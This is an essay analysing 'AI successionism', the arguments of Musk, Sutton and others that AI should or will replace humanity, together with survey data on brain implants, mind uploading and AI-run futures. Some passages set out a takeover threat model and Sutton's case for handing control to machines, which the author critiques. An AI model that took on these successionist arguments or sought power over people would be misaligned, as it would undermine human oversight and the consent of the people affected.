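Musk repeated the 2014 warning on 2 April 2025. He wrote that it "increasingly appears" that humanity is a biological bootloader, and he left out "hope" and "unfortunately". Davis wondered whether Musk had given up, but also saw something like awe in the post.

A year later, Musk warned the jury that AI "could kill us all". He said he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. He argued that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

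On 5 October 2026 (4 October in American time zones), Musk wrote on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He was replying to a follower who said Musk was already calling the technology "SI" in 2014. The post had about 5.6 million views when *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduced it with some of the replies.

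The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and wrote that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his endgame. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, challenged one of Musk's defenders to say whether Musk was right that "we are building a successor species". Ball's interpretation deserves some caution because OpenAI had spent the spring in court against Musk, though Marcus and Miller interpreted Musk in much the same way.

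Musk often says that he wants to extend "the light of consciousness" beyond Earth. In *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, Novak (2026) points out that this phrase does not mention humanity. Novak thinks Musk has no particular loyalty to the human species, expects machines to rule the universe, and believes they should.

On the milder reading, Musk was making a conditional claim that if humanity does turn out to be a bootloader, a universe full of intelligence is better than an empty one. That does not commit him to wanting people gone. He wrote the one-line post in an exchange about who had used which abbreviation first. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes him as reframing his old warning while continuing to highlight AI's risks. Wright reports that only weeks before the post, Musk had endorsed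 a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the leading AI companies to slow down. Musk has also told an interviewer that he is "very pro-human" and wants to make sure that humans are "along for the ride".

The milder reading is probably closer to what Musk meant, since somebody who wanted humanity replaced as soon as possible would be unlikely to ask for a slowdown. But Musk expects at least 99% of future intelligence to be digital, according to Davis, and on either reading of his post, humans are "along for the ride" while machines decide humanity's future. In 2014 he considered this a bad outcome and hoped to avoid it, but by 2026 he could describe it, even if half in jest, as a way for humanity to succeed.

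### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton has made the argument that Musk only hinted at. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the method by which a machine learns from trial and error, and co-wrote its standard textbook. In an interview with Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable":

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
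2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

These steps are only a prediction, and Sutton gives separate reasons to welcome the outcome. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. In his view, living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the minds they design and can therefore improve them. He thinks humans should be proud of starting this last stage, and he says it is "our choice" whether to regard the machines as offspring or to be horrified by them.

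Sutton had presented an earlier version of this argument at a University of Toronto conference in 2023. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton thought it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and suggested regarding some of them as more like citizens than tools. He exempted self-driving cars. In the abstract for a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton recommended embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Its target is a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

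### Testing the argument

To get from Sutton's prediction to successionism, someone has to add two claims about value. One is that the successors would matter at least as much as people do, because what counts morally is what a being can think and feel, whatever its species. The other is that people should therefore stand aside. The whole argument then runs as follows:

- Superintelligence is coming, whatever anyone decides.
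- The most intelligent beings end up with the power.
- The machines' existence would be at least as valuable as ours.
- So humans should welcome the machines as successors and should not try to hold on to control.

Patel accepted the prediction, and he may have conceded too much. It is hard to stop a technology without a world government, but governments did phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals, however, and there is no comparable substitute for superintelligence. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all supported a slowdown, so the people supposedly trapped in the race believed that its pace was still a choice, but President Trump called the idea a "SICK conspiracy" to benefit China. Rifat records agreement even at the Toronto session that technology does not always advance and that individual decisions can matter.

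Intelligence plausibly explains why humans control the fate of gorillas, but it is linked rather weakly to power among individuals, since the cleverest physicists do not run countries. Power also depends on ownership, loyalty and the law, which people currently write. Still, a machine that outperformed everyone at law, business and persuasion would presumably find ways around these constraints, so the inference from intelligence to power is stronger than the comparison with physicists suggests.

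At the Toronto session, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said fears of extermination were overdone because there were "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This seems too generous to humans. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow, a huge, placid relative of the manatee, within about thirty years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741. They did so without any hostility toward the animal, and Davis makes the same point about people who destroy ant colonies when they build houses.

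The claim about value depends on whether the machines would have any experiences. If they would not, a galaxy of brilliant computers would contain nobody to enjoy it, and replacing humanity would be a pure loss. Nobody knows how to settle this. When Anthropic prohibited users from repeatedly acting cruelly towards its models, Musk agreed, writing, "Cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok." Novak insists that AI cannot feel pain. If experts still disagree this much, it would be reckless to stake the future on one answer.

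If the machines do have experiences, and richer ones than ours, Page's charge of speciesism has some force, because being made of silicon would not make it acceptable to torture them. But this gives people a reason to treat the machines well, and possibly to create more of them, without giving them a reason to remove anyone. Parents who have a second child, even a more gifted one, do not have to get rid of the first. Some successionists expect AIs to become humanity's moral superiors, but this makes replacement harder to justify, since a morally superior being would presumably not take over a planet from eight billion people who objected.

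The final step, that people should welcome succession, is the weakest. Even if succession were certain, that would not make it good. Transhumanists ought to see this more easily than anyone, because ageing has so far been inevitable for every human who lived long enough, and they have never accepted that as a reason to celebrate it. Patel made a similar objection to Sutton, saying that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind to expect. Calling the machines offspring does not help much either. Patel said that if the next generation of humans were going to be Nazis, people would worry about handing power to them despite being related to them.

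Davis tries to fill this gap with an argument about purpose. A finch's beak has the purpose of cracking nuts, although nobody designed it, and humanity might in the same sense have the purpose of building superintelligence: "man evolved to mine the silicon." Davis considers the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which people learn that aliens bred them for food. That would explain why humans exist and what they are for, but hardly anyone would embrace it as the meaning of life. Davis thinks building superintelligence is a better candidate because it is both grand and personal, since companies train AI on almost everything people have written. This purpose may be more flattering, but Nozick's example works against any purpose of this kind, because people can learn what they are useful for and still decline to do it.

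One of Sutton's replies is that most people have little influence on the world anyway. They do not control the atom bombs, and as a citizen he often feels that nobody controls the state. This is true of many people, but it is a better argument for giving them more say than for having them give up what they have. Another reply is that humans should avoid feeling entitled, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go one's own way. This applies at least as well to the few people who are building the successors. A laboratory that arranges for machines to inherit the Earth imposes much more on everyone else than a farmer in Bolivia who would like her grandchildren to inherit it.

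Near the end of the interview, Sutton said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. It may conflict with his view that succession is inevitable, because succession is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and if they can refuse it, it isn't inevitable. He could reply that the transition will happen but that each person may choose whether to be augmented. However, those who chose not to would still live under the beings that had gained the resources and power.

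### Successors who used to be human

Sutton's prediction covers "augmented humans" as well as machines, and Émile Torres thinks journalists have gotten this point wrong. Torres is a philosopher and committed critic of Silicon Valley who groups transhumanism with other ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL and calls their believers extremists. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the word "successionism" covers only people who want separate, newly made machines to displace humans. It leaves out people who want to become the successors themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds, and who may strongly oppose being displaced by a machine.

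In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat said to the technology investor Peter Thiel, "I think you would prefer the human race to endure, right?" Thiel hesitated, said that he didn't know, and complained that the question contained many others. Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, and Thiel answered, "Yes." He added that he would also like people to "radically solve these problems", according to the transcript in *The Nation* (2025), and went on to talk about overcoming death.

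Critics have emphasized the pause. Novak says that it "said it all" and does not mention the "yes". The rest of the interview is better evidence of what Thiel thinks. He wants people to be able to change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies. Torres (2025) reports in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that Thiel, when asked about uploading, said "I'd rather have my body" and that he did not want just a program that simulated him. Somebody with these hopes could find it difficult to say whether "the human race" should endure, because the answer depends on whether an immortal with a rebuilt body still belongs to it. Thiel does not appear to be a successionist, but his aim could still be posthumanist if the changes went far enough.

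Torres divides the posthuman programme into two steps, creating a new species and then letting it replace humanity. Some people accept the first step but reject the second, a position Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers this view hopeless, arguing that ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted, so humans would not last long.

The distinction is useful, and it includes people whom the narrower term leaves out. The prediction is less certain because it rests on the assumptions that beings who had once been human would feel nothing for their unmodified relatives, and that they would keep people around only if people were useful. Most rich societies support citizens who are too old or ill to work, and they do so because those citizens have votes, rights and families. Such protections might not survive a very large gap in ability.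 That risk is serious and a good reason to settle the protections first, but it does not mean that extinction would follow.

Torres also overstates the opposition, writing that of the approximately 8.3 billion people on Earth, approximately 8.3 billion do not want digital posthumans to take over. Surveys rarely find unanimous agreement, and Torres's own articles name several people who would favor such a takeover.

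### Leaders who want people to stay in charge

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, opposes the view that machines are humanity's successors. In November 2025 he announced a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) opens with the question "what kind of AI does the world really want?", which he says is probably the most important of our time. His answer, given elsewhere on Microsoft AI's site, is advanced AI that stays controllable and "amplifies human potential, not replaces it".

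In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, a newspaper article from the same month, Suleyman (2025) rejects a system that can improve itself endlessly and "run away with itself". Microsoft would instead build superintelligence for particular domains, and it must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". A system that is superhuman at designing medicines, for example, does not need to be good at politics. Suleyman accepts that this approach could make the systems less capable. He calls acceleration regardless of the consequences "a crazy suicide mission" in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), which reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

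Suleyman's promise deserves the same scrutiny as Musk's post. Microsoft is competing for customers, and a less scrupulous rival could pressure it to relax the promise. Suleyman asked what the world wants and then answered the question himself, so the world did not choose his answer any more than it chose Sutton's. Page and Sutton would add that it is terrible to plan permanent subordination for a being that might have feelings.

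There is still an important difference in how reversible the two positions are. People who stay in control of AI can later grant some machines freedom if they decide the machines deserve it, but if machines take over, people who regret it may be unable to regain control. Suleyman's "forever" is therefore less final than it sounds, because each new generation could reconsider it. A company needs much less permission from the public to keep that choice open than to close it.

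Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models, is harder to place. Torres quotes his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as evidence that he too wants a posthuman future. Amodei writes there that if AI brings "a century of medical progress in a few years", people may live much longer, and might also gain the ability to increase human intelligence or "radically modify human biology". He adds that uploaded minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but that they carry risks.

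Torres takes this to mean that the risks are obstacles on the way to transcendence, "the ultimate end-goal". The quoted words do not support that reading. They are forecasts hedged with "possible", "chance" and "might", and people can predict an outcome without wanting it. "Transcend its physical limitations" does sound more approving than a plain forecast, and Amodei clearly finds some of these prospects attractive. But a longer life is compatible with remaining human, and he has not presented uploading as Anthropic's purpose.

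Amodei has also criticised the way his industry talks. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay mostly about curing disease and reducing poverty, he complained of AI leaders who speak like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world by themselves. His call for a slowdown in September 2026 is consistent with this criticism. The same essay, as Wright reports, warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", which is a reason to keep developing it. If Anthropic's models do produce a century of medical progress in a few years, they could also make it possible to redesign human biology, whether or not Amodei wanted that.

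### How common these views are among AI staff

The famous people quoted so far may not be typical of those who work on AI, and observers disagree about how common their views are. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that he meets many people in AI who believe "it would be good to wipe out people", some of whom think it unethical to have human babies when they should be committed to the AI of the future. Torres, who quotes him, calls the replacement of humans by separate AIs "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley. The *Wall Street Journal* essay calls a lack of concern about AIs pushing humanity aside "a niche position in the AI world", though one with influential believers. In *Handing over humanity*, written after three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo (2026) reports overhearing people say that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if something better took its place, but says that successionism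 does not seem common.

None of these observers counted how many people hold the view, and Lanier's "many" could mean a dozen or a thousand. Their impressions may also overstate how common it is, because someone who says at dinner that humans should die out is much more memorable than ten engineers who disagree. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, a market researcher, held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a San Francisco mansion. It drew enough people to fill the mansion, but some of them may have come to disagree.

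A survey of staff would need careful wording, because a person can think succession is likely without thinking it acceptable, or think it acceptable without wanting it. Even a good survey would not show who has influence. If 2% of engineers were successionists, it would matter a great deal whether the chief executive was one of them.

Teslo found that a different attitude, which people in San Francisco call "handover", was much more common. In this view, humanity survives in comfort and lets a benevolent AI direct its future. She asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. An employee of a large AI company, who is not a successionist, told her that he expected something like this. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point", he could see no other option, and it was much better than everyone dying.

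## Surveys on brain implants, enhanced humans and mind uploading

Pollsters have asked the public about brain implants for longer than about any other change that Altman, Musk and Sutton have discussed. Most Americans would refuse an implant that made them think faster, though about as many would approve of one that helped a paralysed person move. Smaller surveys on enhanced humans and mind uploading have found majorities against both. The size of those majorities depends a good deal on how the researchers worded the question and whom they counted.

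### A chip for faster thinking

In 2016 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 4,726 US adults whether they would want a surgically implanted chip that gave them a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information". About 66% would not want one and 32% would. Pew surveyed 10,260 adults on the subject in November 2021 and reported in *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) that 78% would not want a chip that let them process information better, and 20% would.

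A large majority turned the chip down in both surveys. The share was 12 points higher in the second survey, five years later, which may reflect growing resistance or the differences between the questions. The 2016 chip also improved concentration, which may have made it more appealing, and Pew calls the two descriptions similar but not identical.

When Pew asked in 2021 whether widespread use of these brain chips would be good or bad for society, 56% called it a bad idea, 13% called it a good one, and 31% were not sure. The share who called it a bad idea was 22 points lower than the share who would refuse a chip themselves, so some people who would refuse one had no firm view about others having it. Under Mill's harm principle, only an objection based on harm to others could justify stopping people from having the chips.

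Pew also asked people to choose between two statements, and 63% chose the one saying that widespread use of the chips "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross". The other, which 35% chose, described the chips as one more way in which humans try to better themselves. Almost everyone chose one of the two, presumably including many of those who were unsure about the effect on society.

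Respondents did see benefits. Some 62% thought the chips would probably or definitely make people more productive at work, and 59% expected new innovation and problem-solving. But only 24% thought that people would make better decisions, while 31% expected worse ones. Many of the fears were about other people's use of the chips:

- 78% thought it likely that people would use the chips before anyone fully understood the effects on health.
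- 70% thought the chips would probably go too far in eliminating natural differences between people.
- 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one.
- 57% expected a wider gap between higher and lower earners, and 10% a narrower one.

The answers about pressure matter most for democratic legitimacy. If 78% would not want the chip and 60% expect people to feel pressure to have it, at least 38% of adults must hold both views. These people expect the chip to become hard to refuse, much as a memory drug does for the law student whose classmates take it. They could be wrong, but they are objecting to a harm and not just expressing distaste.

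Only 5% of respondents had heard a lot about such implants, and 32% had heard a little. Those who had heard something were almost exactly as likely as everyone else to call the implants a bad idea (55%), somewhat more likely to call them a good idea (19%), and less likely to be unsure. This is only weak evidence about how learning more would change people's views, because people who follow the subject may differ in other ways.

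### The same chip as a treatment

Opinion on brain implants reverses when the purpose is medical, so the 78% should not be reported as a rejection of implants in general. In the same survey, 77% favoured implants that allow paralysed people to move more, with only 8% opposed, and 64% supported using implants to treat age-related decline in mental abilities.

Support falls as the medical need does. Pew Research Center found that 32% favoured implants that would turn thoughts into text, 34% opposed them and 32% were unsure. The even split may reflect the fact that these implants could be a treatment for someone who cannot speak or a convenience for someone who dislikes typing. Only 25% favoured implants that would let people search the internet by thought, and 42% opposed them. Altman wanted something close to this from a brain interface in 2025.

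The purpose may matter so much, even when the device is the same, because people weigh the risks against the benefits. A paralysed man has much more to gain from brain surgery than a healthy accountant who wants to work faster. Somebody could reason this way without any belief about nature or human limits, and would change her mind if the operation became safe enough.

Some of the evidence fits that explanation. When Pew Research Center asked about goals without naming a method, 47% of Americans were at least somewhat excited about techniques that would let some people process information far more quickly and accurately, and excitement outweighed concern. It is much easier to be excited that "some people" could do this than to want the operation oneself, so the gap between this 47% and the 20% who want the implant does not measure the effect of mentioning surgery. Still, many people evidently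 like the idea of faster, more accurate thinking more than the idea of a brain chip.

Risk cannot be the whole story, though. Pew found the same distinction for other technologies, and in one case the enhancement in question was merely cosmetic:

| Technology | A use meant to treat or help | A use without medical need |
|---|---|---|
| Brain implant | 77% favour restoring movement | 42% oppose searching the internet by thought |
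| Gene editing | 71% favour treating a condition that a person already has | 74% oppose making a baby more attractive |
| Robotic exoskeleton | 79% favour helping people with physical limitations | 49% oppose extra strength for recreation |

An exoskeleton is a powered frame worn over the body. Few people are likely to consider exoskeletons as dangerous as brain surgery, yet about half of Americans objected to using them for fun.

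People do not reject all enhancement. When asked about an exoskeleton that would help workers lift heavy objects, 62% of respondents considered it no different from other ways humans have tried to better themselves. The exoskeleton is an enhancement because it gives a healthy worker more strength than any human has, but it has an obvious use and the worker can take it off at the end of the shift.

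The line between treatment and enhancement is also blurry in places. Most people consider restoring an 80-year-old's memory to what it was at 50 to be treatment, but they would presumably consider the same improvement in a 50-year-old to be enhancement. Sumner Norman of Merge Labs has a point when he describes restoration and augmentation as a continuum, but public approval does not necessarily extend along all of it. A company that moves from patients to healthy customers will go from a use that 77% of the public favours to one that most people do not want for themselves.

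### An off switch

In the 2021 survey, 59% of Americans said widespread use of the chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, while 31% said this would make no difference and 9% said it would make the chips less acceptable. A smaller majority, 53%, said the chips would be more acceptable if they did not require surgery.

The 59% of Americans who said an off switch would make a brain chip "more acceptable" may include people who still oppose it, since a person who moves from thinking the idea appalling to thinking it merely bad also finds it more acceptable. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 20% who would want a chip.

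Respondents felt similarly about editing the genes of embryos to reduce the risk of serious disease. Pew Research Center found that 53% would find gene editing more acceptable if doctors used it only on adults, who could consent, and 48% would if the changes did not pass to later generations. In each case, many people were more comfortable when the person being changed had a choice and when the change did not affect anyone else.

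Democratic legitimacy requires much the same when power is exercised over a whole population. An implant with an off switch gives one person some of that control. Uploading would offer very little of it if the procedure destroyed the brain, and replacing humanity would offer none. Merge Labs' plan falls in between, since a user could presumably switch off the device but might not be able to undo the gene therapy.

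The survey gives less support to the idea that people want the government to take charge. 65% said the people who get the chips should play a major role in setting standards for them, and 64% said the same of the doctors who implant them. Only 46% said so of the manufacturers and 44% of federal agencies. Half of respondents worried more that government regulation would not go far enough, and 47% that it would go too far. Most Democrats were in the first group and most Republicans in the second. Yet 83% wanted the chips to pass stricter tests than ordinary medical devices, which probably only a government could enforce.

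### Enhanced humans and hybrids

Pew did not ask whether the chips should be banned, but the Sentience Institute, an American non-profit that studies the moral status of animals and AI, has asked about bans. Its AIMS survey is mainly about how people think humans should treat AI systems that can feel. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the first wave, conducted with 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021.

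Respondents saw statements such as "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans." They could choose one of six answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or tick "no opinion". Of those who gave an opinion, 63% agreed at least somewhat with a ban on AI-enhanced humans, and 65% with a ban on robot-human hybrids.

Leaving out people without an opinion raises the published level of support. On average, 15% of respondents had no opinion about the bans. If 54 out of 100 respondents support a ban and 15 have no opinion, the published figure is 54 divided by 85, or a little over 63%. A published figure p corresponds to p × (1 − n) of everyone asked, where n is the share with no opinion.

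| Global ban on | 2021, among those with an opinion | 2021, among everyone asked (estimate) | 2023 supplement, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI | 58% | 49% | 70% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 63% | 54% | 71% |
| Robot-human hybrids | 65% | 55% | 72% |

The estimates apply the average no-opinion rate of 15% to all three bans, so each could be off by a few points. Including people with no opinion reduces support for banning sentient AI from a comfortable majority to about half. Support for banning enhanced humans probably remains above half, since it would fall below that only if more than 21% of respondents had no opinion on that item. Neither way of counting is wrong, and elections also ignore people who don't vote, but a claim that "most Americans" want a ban is about all Americans, including those with no opinion.

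*AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* puts support for banning enhanced humans at 71% in 2023, compared with 63% in 2021. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the 71% comes from a separate supplement, not a repeat of the 2021 survey. For the supplement, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) questioned 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. The statements about bans had the same wording in both surveys, but the supplement also included questions about the risks of AI, including human extinction, while the main survey concentrated on the moral treatment of AI.

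The item on sentient AI shows roughly how much context like this can matter. In the supplement, 70% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 62% in the main 2023 survey, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. This gap is also eight points, even though the two surveys overlapped in time. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared the two main waves and found that only nine of 93 changes since 2021 were statistically significant. Support for bans on technologies related to AI sentience had risen, but they treat this as a raw change that might not last. A good part of the apparent rise on enhanced humans may therefore come from the questionnaire.

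Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. In the supplement, 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI down, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. Those add up to 108%, so some respondents seem to have agreed with both. All the statements about bans began with "I support", so this tendency would have raised the measured support for every ban.

It is also unclear what people thought they were banning. The survey did not define "AI-enhanced humans" or "robot-human hybrids", and *AI Policy Insights* admits that nobody knows what respondents had in mind. It presumes that they imagined something futuristic and not a hearing aid with AI in it, which is surely right for most of them. But a paralysed woman who moves a robotic arm with a brain implant is a robot-human hybrid in a fairly literal sense. In late 2021, about 55% of AIMS respondents wanted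 to ban hybrids, while 77% of Pew's respondents favoured implants to restore movement. If the two samples represent the same public, about a third of Americans or more held both views. They were probably thinking of a patient when Pew asked and of something like a cyborg soldier when the AIMS researchers did, which would make their answers consistent.

For the same reason, these results are a poor guide to legislation. A law banning AI-enhanced humans would have to define them, and support for it would depend on whether the definition covered the patient. The results are better evidence of a general unease about combining people with machines.

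That unease bears on the argument that merging with AI would protect people from it. In the supplement, 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 71% supported banning AI-enhanced humans. The wording of the two items differed slightly, and polls devoted to superintelligence cover opinion on it more fully. But these results give no sign that the public shares Altman's 2017 view that merging is the safer option.

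The Sentience Institute has since run main surveys in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), which announced the latest results that December, concentrates on sentient AI, and the figures given here for enhanced humans and hybrids date from mid-2023. In the main surveys, support for a ban on sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 69% in November 2026. The researchers combine the three bans into a single measure of caution, so they evidently expect people who support one ban to tend to support the others. If they do, support for banning enhanced humans has probably also grown since 2021, though perhaps more slowly than the rise from 63% to 71% suggests.

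### Mind uploading

The 2023 supplement also found that 59% of Americans opposed mind uploading, a rare figure for public opinion on the subject. Pauketat and colleagues asked about it in two ways. In one question, respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement of support for people one day using technology to "upload their minds into computers". In the other, they read arguments for and against uploading and placed themselves on a scale between the two. The arguments in favor were that uploaded people might use fewer resources, escape disease, and be more intelligent and better able to improve the world. The opposing arguments were that they might no longer be truly human and that uploading might distract from improving the real world.

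*AI Policy Insights* doesn't specify which question produced the 59%, which matters because the two could be biased in different ways. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, so the bare statement would understate opposition. The scale is fairer because it gives both sides, but the answers then depend on how well the researchers chose the arguments. Neither version mentions whether the original person would survive the procedure or how copying large numbers of workers would affect the job market.

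Opposition to uploading was lower than support for banning AI-enhanced humans, even though uploading is a far more drastic change. Some people may dislike uploading without wanting to forbid it. Others may find it too remote to worry about, or may have warmed to it after reading about its benefits. Whatever the reason, the public does not seem to rank these technologies by how far they would depart from human life today.

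In the 2021 survey, Pauketat and colleagues found that people felt more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for some other kinds of AI. Someone could consistently vote against uploading and still insist that nobody mistreat the uploads if they were created anyway.

Psychologists have studied who approves of uploading more than how many people do. The Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues have found that people who score high on Machiavellianism, a cold and manipulative approach to others, are more likely to approve of it. In the group's earlier studies, people who were more sensitive to sexual disgust or more concerned with moral purity tended to condemn uploading, while those more familiar with science fiction tended to approve. *AI Policy Insights* offers guesses about why people oppose combining humans with AI. They may want to protect what they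 see as distinctively human, prefer things as they are, or be prejudiced against non-biological minds.

Supporters of uploading could misuse this research to dismiss the opposition as squeamish, and opponents could misuse it to dismiss supporters as schemers. But an argument can be sound even if the people who like it are unpleasant, and a person who feels disgust at uploading may also have noticed that it would be irreversible. The findings are more useful as a warning about how a public debate might go. Disgust is not a reason that people who do not share it can accept, so opponents who want to meet Rawls's standard of public reason will need to talk about survival, consent and the effect on everyone else.

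Studies of this kind also can't replace a poll, because researchers who study attitudes to digital minds often recruit through online platforms such as Prolific, where people sign up to take part in studies. In 2024 Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS survey to their usual national sample and to 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific's "representative sample" option. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. For example, 57% of the Prolific group supported banning sentient AI, compared with 66% of the national sample. The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, but adjusting for such differences did not reliably close the gaps. Psychologists can still use such a sample to study which traits go with approval of uploading, but the level of approval in the sample, or a rise in it, is not a reliable estimate for the country.

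### Religion, sex and age

Religion divides Americans more sharply on brain chips than sex or age does. Pew Research Center found that 81% of highly religious Americans considered chips for faster thinking to be meddling with nature, compared with 50% of those with low religious commitment. White evangelical Protestants mostly agreed that it was meddling (79%), while 61% of atheists and 55% of agnostics thought the chips were no different from other efforts at self-improvement.

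Even among the least religious Americans, 44% thought widespread use of the chips would be bad for society and only 20% thought it would be good. These figures don't support the argument, which a developer might make, that the opposition rests on religious doctrine and so fails Rawls's test of public reason. Without the devout, the majority against the chips would be smaller and less certain, but critics would still outnumber supporters by about two to one.

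Both men and women were more likely to call the chips a bad idea for society than a good one, but women were more negative. Among women, 6% called them a good idea and 61% a bad one, compared with 20% and 50% among men. No more than a third of people wanted a chip for themselves in any of the groups Pew compared by sex, religious commitment or familiarity with the idea.

After Pew controlled for religion, education and sex, the youngest and oldest adults were about equally likely to want the chip. This gives developers little reason to expect a younger generation to welcome brain implants. Adults under 30 were more interested than older adults in some other changes, especially greater strength and better vision.

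### Outside the United States

Pew's surveys and AIMS cover only Americans. The best evidence on implants from other countries comes from a YouGov poll of adults in 17 markets in February 2024, shortly after Neuralink's first human implant. Simeon (2024), in *Computer chip technology*, reports that 20% of respondents would consider having a chip implanted in their brain if the technology became commercially available. Men were again more willing than women, by 25% to 15%.

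| Market | Would consider a brain chip |
|---|---|
| India (urban sample) | 38% |
| Indonesia (online sample) | 35% |
| United Arab Emirates | 35% |
| Italy | 20% |
| Poland | 20% |
| Great Britain | 11% |
| United States | 11% |

YouGov did not say what the chip would do. One respondent may have been thinking about recovering from a stroke and another about talking to a chatbot, so the figures mix treatment with enhancement. The American result is still a useful check on Pew's. In YouGov's poll, 76% of Americans would not consider a chip, close to the 78% in Pew's survey who would not want one. Fewer were willing in YouGov's poll (11%) than in Pew's (20%), perhaps because YouGov let people answer that they were unsure and did not describe a particular benefit.

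Attitudes to implants differ widely between countries, which makes it harder to speak of "the public" rejecting them. Interest in implants is as low in the United States, where Neuralink, Merge Labs and OpenAI are based, as in any other country listed. Simeon's figures for Hong Kong and Singapore, where 65% would not consider a chip, show less resistance than the 79% in Britain and 77% in Germany. But even in India, which had the highest share of willing respondents, that share was well short of half.

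Some of the contrast may come from the samples. YouGov surveyed about 500 to 2,000 people in each place, all over the internet. Its respondents represented only city dwellers in India and Mexico, and only people who are online in Indonesia and Hong Kong. If rural Indians are more religious and less interested in technology than urban Indians, the true figure for India could be much lower than 38%, but there is no way to estimate the difference from this survey.

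There is much less survey evidence on enhanced humans and uploading. The AIMS researchers asked only Americans about these, and Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. The all-affected principle would give the other 96% a say in any general move towards uploading, and their answers could differ from the American ones. Urban Indians are more than three times as willing as Americans to consider a brain chip, and they might also be more open to uploading. Or they might see a much greater difference than Americans do between having a brain chip and leaving one's body behind.

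## Surveys on the futures that AI companies call success

Implants and uploads would change the people who had them, but AI could also take over people's work and decisions without altering their bodies. Many of the people building AI describe success as a world where nobody needs a job and a benevolent superintelligence runs things better than governments do. A November 2026 poll found that most Americans did not want to live in such a world.

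### The Blue Rose poll

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, a sample meant to represent American adults, about hopeful outcomes instead of disasters. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the main results:

- 65% opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure.
- 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions.
- 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI.
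- 72% opposed legal rights for AI.
- 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.
- 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing.

Teslo calls this a rejection of "AI gone right". That is mostly fair, though respondents who distrust AI may have imagined a disaster whatever the question described. The survey items also don't describe any one company's plan. Suleyman of Microsoft wants AI to stay subordinate to people, so the 68% agree with him. Legal rights for AI are closer to Sutton's hopes than to anything a company is selling.

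A world without work is a much more common prediction. Teslo describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. Lin agreed that people should be angry with him and with everyone else developing AI. He explained why this did not trouble him much: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

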